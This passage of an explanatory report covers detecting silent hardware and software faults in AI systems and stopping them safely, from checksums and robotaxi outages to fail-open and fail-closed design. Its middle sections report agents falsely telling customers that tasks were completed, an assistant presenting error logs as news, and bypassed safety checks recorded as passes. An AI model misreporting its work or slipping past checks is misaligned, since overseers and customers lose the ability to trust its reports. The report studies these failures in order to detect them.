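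In bfloat16, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the program needs a threshold for flagging errors. The standard formula for the threshold multiplies the number of terms by the size of a rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in float32 but about 32 in bfloat16, so Ma and colleagues tested the checksum in float32. It flagged errors on only one of their 15 faulty machines.

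Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences in 20,000 correct bfloat16 products and extrapolated a threshold that should give one false alarm per million products. He then flipped single bits in the results:

| Flipped bit | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

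Before collecting data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90% of flips in exponent bits, but the check caught only 76%. The missed flips in the lowest bits matter less, since they changed an entry by about 3% at most, and errors that small seldom alter a finished model's output. The test used random matrices on one type of GPU and damaged only the results, so the rates may differ in a real model.

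Khosla's analysis program also missed some of the largest errors at first. A few flips turned the difference between the sums into infinity or NaN, which the comparison with the threshold didn't flag.

### Range checks and duplicate execution

A range check tests only whether a number is possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no entry of *AB* can exceed the length of its row in *A* times the length of its column in *B*. The row (3, 4) has length 5 and the column (6, 8) has length 10, so their entry can't exceed 50. The wrong value 58 fails this check, but a wrong value of 30 would pass. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) nevertheless reports that checks based on this inequality detected faults about as well as a checksum method in the layers tested, with much lower overhead. This is probably because the errors that matter most are large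 enough to exceed even a loose limit.

In duplicate execution, the program does a calculation twice and compares the results. This works for every kind of calculation, not just matrix products, but it doubles the computation. As with repeated training steps, it is safer to do the second run on a different chip. Using a different type of hardware can also expose some software faults. For example, the code that triggered Anthropic's compiler bug on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors.

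Operators can reduce the extra computation by repeating only a sample of requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that replays a model's output on a trusted copy, using the same random choices so that the two should almost always agree. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model with normal weights from one with weights compressed to 4 bits. Customers who have a copy of the model could also use such a method. *DiFR* cites tests of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61 to 72% similar to those of the reference version.

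### Known-answer tests on a live service

LM-Fix detects damaged weights with a known-answer test, which runs a fixed input and compares the result with a stored correct output. Operators can also run such tests regularly on a live service. Comparing output text is inefficient because many faults shift token probabilities without changing which token comes out. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) instead compares the probabilities, where the provider reveals them. This method detected changes as small as a single step of further training, at a fraction of the cost of earlier methods.

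But a test this sensitive also reacts to harmless changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that the configuration behind a hosted model continuously drifts and rotates through many states, even while the provider considers the model unchanged. Unlike a customer, an operator who knows about planned changes can discount them.

Intermittent faults also take many tests to find. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, 100 test requests have a 55% chance of reaching it at least once, and it takes about 370 to raise the chance to 95%. Each test should start a new conversation, because follow-up messages tend to go to the same server.

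### Errors described as success

Agents can make faults even harder to find by turning an error into a convincing report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a case in Wu's personal assistant, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs. One job searched some 290 notes for common themes. A malformed character caused an error, and a logging function wrote the error messages into the same channel as the data. The next model, which was meant to look for patterns, found "HTTP Error 400" repeated many times and produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The assistant sent it to Wu as routine news. Sending error messages to a separate channel fixed the problem.

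Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents that had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the incidents. The tests were more effective than this suggests, because the collection leaves out every fault they caught in time. The collection covers only one system, and Wu classified the incidents himself with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper.

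Agents also claim to have finished tasks they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* examined 1,730 failed runs from a customer-service benchmark in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent told the customer it had done something that the database didn't show. Injected faults did not cause these failures, but an agent that encounters a fault can make the same false claim. The share was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That suggests independent checks help, although telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

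Having a second model read the conversation worked poorly, because confident closing messages misled these judges too. If a person reviewed the 10% of runs that each method ranked most suspicious, they would find 13% of the false claims using the best model judge and 72% using a simple program that weighs words and short phrases. In 1,000 runs, about 70 of them with false claims, the program would flag 100 runs, catching about 50 of the false claims and missing about 20. The other 50 flagged runs would be false alarms. The program needs training examples from the same kind of work, and did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Checking the database directly would be more reliable than either method.

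### Diagnosing agents from their records

An operator who knows that a run failed still needs to find out what to repair. AgentChaosBench, the benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tests whether language models can diagnose a fault from a trace, the record of every step in a run. It contains 275 traces from five multi-agent applications, including one that writes database queries and one that drafts books. Of the traces, 250 contain one of ten types of fault and 25 have none.

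The best of the five models tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It located the faulty part in 31% of the traces that had a labelled location, and got both right in 22%. The next table shows how many of the 25 traces for each fault type had the right fault among the model's first three guesses.

| Fault | Right fault in first three guesses |
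|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | 23 |
| Slow tool | 11 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 |
| Corrupted tool output | 4 |
| Same tool call repeated | 2 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 |
| Oversized text fills the model's context | 0 |

Explicit errors were easy to find, but a bypassed safety check was nearly invisible because the trace recorded an ordinary "pass". Access to a clean trace of the same task raised another model's success at finding oversized text by 55 percentage points and slow tools by 35. It didn't help with the bypass, because the clean trace also recorded a "pass".

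Despite the poor result for repeated calls, a few lines of ordinary code could flag three identical calls, because the trace summary lists how often each call occurred. *When Agentic Executions Fail* leaves such rule-based detectors to future work. Giving DeepSeek the full traces instead of one-line summaries of each step raised the cost from $1.91 to $16.45, with similar accuracy.

False alarms differed greatly between models. DeepSeek recognised 22 of the 25 clean traces as clean, while the smallest model recognised only one.

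### Missed faults, false alarms and cost

When faults are rare, most alarms are false even at a very low false-alarm rate. A language model with 32 blocks and seven large multiplications per block performs 224 of them to read a prompt. With Khosla's threshold, a GPU that reads one 4,096-token prompt per second would raise about 0.8 false alarms per hour. ByteDance found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training, over which this rate would produce about 28 million false alarms. The comparison is rough because one incident can include many errors, but the gap is very large.

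Such a check can still be worthwhile if responding to an alarm takes little time. Repeating one multiplication takes a fraction of a second, whereas removing a healthy GPU from service leaves an expensive machine idle. An operator could therefore repeat the multiplication after every alarm and remove a GPU only if it raises far more alarms than the others. *ReaLM* (2025) proposes doing fewer repeats by ignoring errors too small or too rare to affect the model's answers.

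An alarm also has to change what the agent does. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents whose tools returned incomplete or wrong data without an error message. Attaching a warning to the suspect data hardly reduced wrong answers, because many agents mentioned the warning but still gave a number. When a short instruction allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", the rate of wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%.

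Detectors can fail silently too. For months, 67 automated checks in Wu's system had been running an empty program, which always passed. He discovered this when he deliberately broke something to test a new check, and the check still passed.

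## Stopping safely

If a detector finds a fault that the system can't repair or work around, the system has to stop. This is easy for an agent that pays a company's invoices, because it only has to hold back further payments. But a self-driving car on a motorway can't just switch off, because it would keep rolling with nobody steering it.

### What a safe stop requires

A fail-safe system responds to a fault by moving to a state that does no harm. On a train, air pressure in a long pipe holds the brakes off, so the brakes come on if the pipe bursts. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, at least for a while. Aircraft controls have to be fail-operational because an aircraft has no safe state in mid-air. A driverless car needs some of both. It is usually safe once it has stopped at the roadside, but to get there it has to steer and brake for several more seconds despite the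 fault.

A safe stop needs a safe state, a part that still works and can bring the system to that state, and a trigger that fires when it should. Whether a state is safe depends on the circumstances. A stopped train is safe because signals hold back the trains behind it, but not if it is on fire in a tunnel. The part that stops the system must survive the fault, so an emergency program is useless if it runs only on the computer that has failed. A trigger can fire too late, or fire when nothing is wrong and stop the system in a dangerous place.

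### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha designed the Simplex architecture for systems whose best controller is too complicated to verify. That controller, today often a neural network, normally runs the system. There is also a simple backup controller, which engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. A switching rule gives the backup control before the system reaches a state where the backup could no longer prevent harm.

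The rule has to account for what could happen before the next check. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and checks the distance to obstacles twice per second. It needs 10 metres to stop and travels 5 metres between checks. So if the complex controller isn't braking, the simple controller has to take over as soon as a check finds an obstacle less than 15 metres away.

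Perception Simplex applies this idea to detecting obstacles. A neural network drives the car, while a separate program looks for obstacles in the data from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The program uses fixed geometric rules, so engineers can calculate what it is certain to find. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition for an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* as

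*y* ≥ *kx* + *c*

where *k* and *c* depend on the scanner and the program's settings. If *k* were 0.02 and *c* were 0.1 metres, the program would be certain to find an obstacle half a metre high up to 20 metres away. The car would then have to be able to stop within 20 metres. With the same brakes and a half-second delay, this limits it to about 12 metres per second, or 43 kilometres per hour.

If the program detects an obstacle that the network misses, the car makes an emergency stop. But the program has no information about where the lanes are, so the car also brakes for obstacles that aren't in its way.

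### Exchanging information between the two layers

Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal, Sha and their colleagues presented in May 2026, aims to avoid these unnecessary stops. Before braking, the safety layer (the verified program and its override) can send the obstacle's position to the driving software and request a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The network also gives the safety layer the lane positions, so the car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

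Using the network's output in the safety layer is risky. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars (ISO 26262) and aircraft software (DO-178C) prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverifiable output from machine learning. They argue that an exception is acceptable if the function that supplies the output and the one that the safety layer monitors don't depend on each other's output. Lane detection can meet this condition, but a step that prepares the data for obstacle detection can't, because a fault there could hide the same obstacle from both the network and the safety layer.

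The guarantee covers a fault in obstacle detection alone. If lane detection fails too, lane information makes the safety layer less reliable. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes an unsafe action, *f*₂ the same for an unchecked obstacle fault, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Design | Chance of an unsafe action if both functions fail | Example |
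|---|---|---|
| Network alone | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 32% |

Bansal and colleagues accept this loss because a car that misreads the lanes may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does. However, their definition of independence allows lane and obstacle faults to share a cause. In their test car, a single network, TransFuser++, computes both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. One damaged weight in a part that both functions share could corrupt both outputs, so double faults may be more common than they would be if the two functions failed separately.

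The design was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected network crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex versions stopped in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the unprotected network completed all ten runs, Perception Simplex completed one, and the version with lane information completed seven.

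TransFuser++ can't take an obstacle's position from an outside source, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No test combined both kinds of exchange.

The obstacles in the CARLA tests never moved, and there was no other traffic. Every full stop therefore counted as safe, although on a real road somebody may be driving close behind.

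### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

When an automated car can't continue its trip, it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which usually means slowing down and stopping in its lane or at the roadside. J3016, the SAE International standard that defines the levels of automated driving, calls the result a minimal risk condition. A level 3 car may rely on a human driver to take over, but a level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach this condition by itself.

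*Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes the manoeuvre in Autoware, an open-source driving program. The car makes an emergency stop using dead reckoning, which estimates its position from its own movement. Errors in the estimate accumulate. If it drifts by 2% of the distance travelled, it is wrong by 0.6 metres after 30 metres, which may be accurate enough to stop in a lane but not for a long drive to a car park. Autoware keeps copies of the parts needed for this stop on both the main computer and a second one.

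The manoeuvre has to work when the rest of the software is failing, so Yano and Azumi argue that it needs the highest priority for computing time. They also want the software to predict missed deadlines. For example, Autoware's perception runs on a 100-millisecond cycle. If it has barely started after 50 milliseconds, when it is normally half finished, the software could begin the emergency stop without waiting for the other 50. Researchers have methods for each of these tasks, but Yano and Azumi think no combination of them can yet guarantee the safety of the whole system.

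United Nations Regulation 157 sets rules for cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver remains available. The car first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before slowing down with its hazard lights on. It is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate from 100 kilometres per hour takes about seven seconds and almost 100 metres. Gentle braking gives the drivers behind time to react, but the car's steering and sensors must keep working for longer.

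### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

More than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in Wuhan that evening. The police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. At least one car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, where its doors could open but traffic passing on both sides made getting out dangerous.

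The emergency help also failed. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. Another pressed the emergency button several times, and the call disconnected each time. He called customer service more than 20 times before anybody answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* put the longest waits at nearly two hours. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars, according to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*.

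Baidu had not disclosed the cause or its repairs by early September, although Wuhan's transport authority had said in April that the findings would become public (FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026)). Press reports give two conflicting explanations.

One explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered the minimal-risk manoeuvre in each of them. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column published 100 days after the outage, presents this as fact but gives no source. In Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown the more likely cause.

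According to the other account, Baidu's engineers sent the cars a command to stop where they were and collect data. NOWnews, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, describes this as the investigation's preliminary finding. The car website Carscoops attributes it to an unnamed source and puts the number of cars at about 200.

In both accounts, the fault was in what triggered the stop, since the cars' sensors and brakes could have been working normally. A lost connection can be a good reason to end a trip, but it doesn't justify stopping in the middle lane if the car's sensors and steering still work, and collecting data never justifies stopping there.

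### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis got stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo's explanation, which the Cyprus Mail reports, is much more specific than anything Baidu has published. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they occasionally request confirmation from remote staff. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if one crossing in 20 had led to a request, staff would have received more than 350 on top of their usual work. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

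The blackout began outside Waymo's system, but it exposed an internal weakness in the confirmation process. Waymo had set up that process early in its deployment, and by December its fleet had grown to over 2,500 cars across several cities. The company said it was adapting the process to this scale and giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also means that a person checks fewer of the difficult crossings.

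### When a whole fleet stops

If one robotaxi stops in its lane, other drivers go around it until staff move it. If each car in a city's fleet of 500 does this once every 1,000 hours, the fleet averages one stop every two hours. A few crews can handle that if the stops are independent.

But the cars share servers, software and a power grid, so they can all stop at once. An engineer considering one car can reasonably prefer a prompt stop to driving on with a doubtful connection, but when 100 cars stop together, they become the main danger. If ten crews need 20 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars takes 200 minutes, and traffic jams will delay the crews further. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) cites analysts who think the designers of Baidu's safe stop may not have allowed for the effect of a mass failure on public traffic.

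Several changes would reduce this danger. A car whose sensors still work could pull out of traffic before stopping. Operators could send any non-urgent stop command to a few cars first, and the cars' own software could reject such commands in moving traffic. Operators would also need enough remote staff for the worst day rather than the average one, though paying people who are idle most of the time is expensive.

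Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, and Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, want operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size. The conditions are meant to ensure that operators can handle large-scale failures. California's regulators said they were looking into the San Francisco incident.

Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April and resumed after an industry-wide safety review ended in late June, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By August, Baidu's cars were taking passengers again in some outer districts of Wuhan, where roads are less busy than in the centre.

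### When the checker itself fails

A system is fail-closed if it halts when its checking component fails, and fail-open if it continues unchecked. During the San Francisco blackout, the Waymo cars that waited for overloaded staff to answer failed closed.

Suppose a program checks every payment an invoice agent wants to make, and then crashes. The company can compare the costs of halting and continuing. Continuing costs *p* × *H* per hour, where *p* is the number of bad payments per hour that the checker would have stopped and *H* is the average loss from each. If the agent makes 50 payments an hour, one in 1,000 is bad and each bad one loses €2,000, then continuing costs 0.05 × 2,000, or €100 per hour. If halting costs only €20 per hour in late fees, the agent should halt.

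The weak point of this calculation is *p*, because a checker seldom crashes at random. If an unusual request makes it crash, that request is the first to go through unchecked, and *p* during the outage may be far higher than in normal operation. A low average loss can also include a small chance of an enormous one. Failing closed is therefore better in doubtful cases, provided that stopping causes little loss.

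Sometimes stopping does more harm than continuing. An electronic lock on a fire exit should open when its controls fail, because trapped people could die, whereas an intruder will probably only steal something. When stopping and continuing are both dangerous, the system can continue for a short time while limiting the harm it could do. If a car's obstacle monitor fails on a motorway, the car could slow down and leave at the next exit. The invoice agent could keep making payments below €200.

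A system may also fail open without anyone intending it. In Wu's assistant, the 67 checks that ran an empty program let everything through for months. Khosla's analysis program missed errors that produced NaN because it flagged only checksum differences above a threshold. It would have caught them if it had accepted only differences below the threshold.

The same principle applies to the payment checker. If the agent's software pays unless the checker objects, a crashed checker lets every payment through, whereas software that waits for approval makes no payments. Each approval also has to refer to a particular payment, because otherwise the software could reuse an old approval that a crashed checker left in memory.

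### Legal requirements

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may serve this purpose, but no particular method is compulsory. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The Act leaves the developer to define that state and decide whether the system should fail open or closed.

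High-risk systems include AI used for certain listed purposes, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably not qualify. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

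Article 15 doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle legislation. The Act only requires the EU to take the same principles into account when it writes new rules under that legislation.

China is preparing a more specific rule. According to the 凤凰网 column, a June 2026 draft of a mandatory national standard requires an automated car's onboard system to handle an unstable connection or the failure of remote assistance. This rule addresses the cause of the Wuhan outage if the cars stopped because they lost contact with the servers, but it would have made no difference if Baidu's engineers ordered them to stop, because the connection would have been working and the cars would have been obeying the command.
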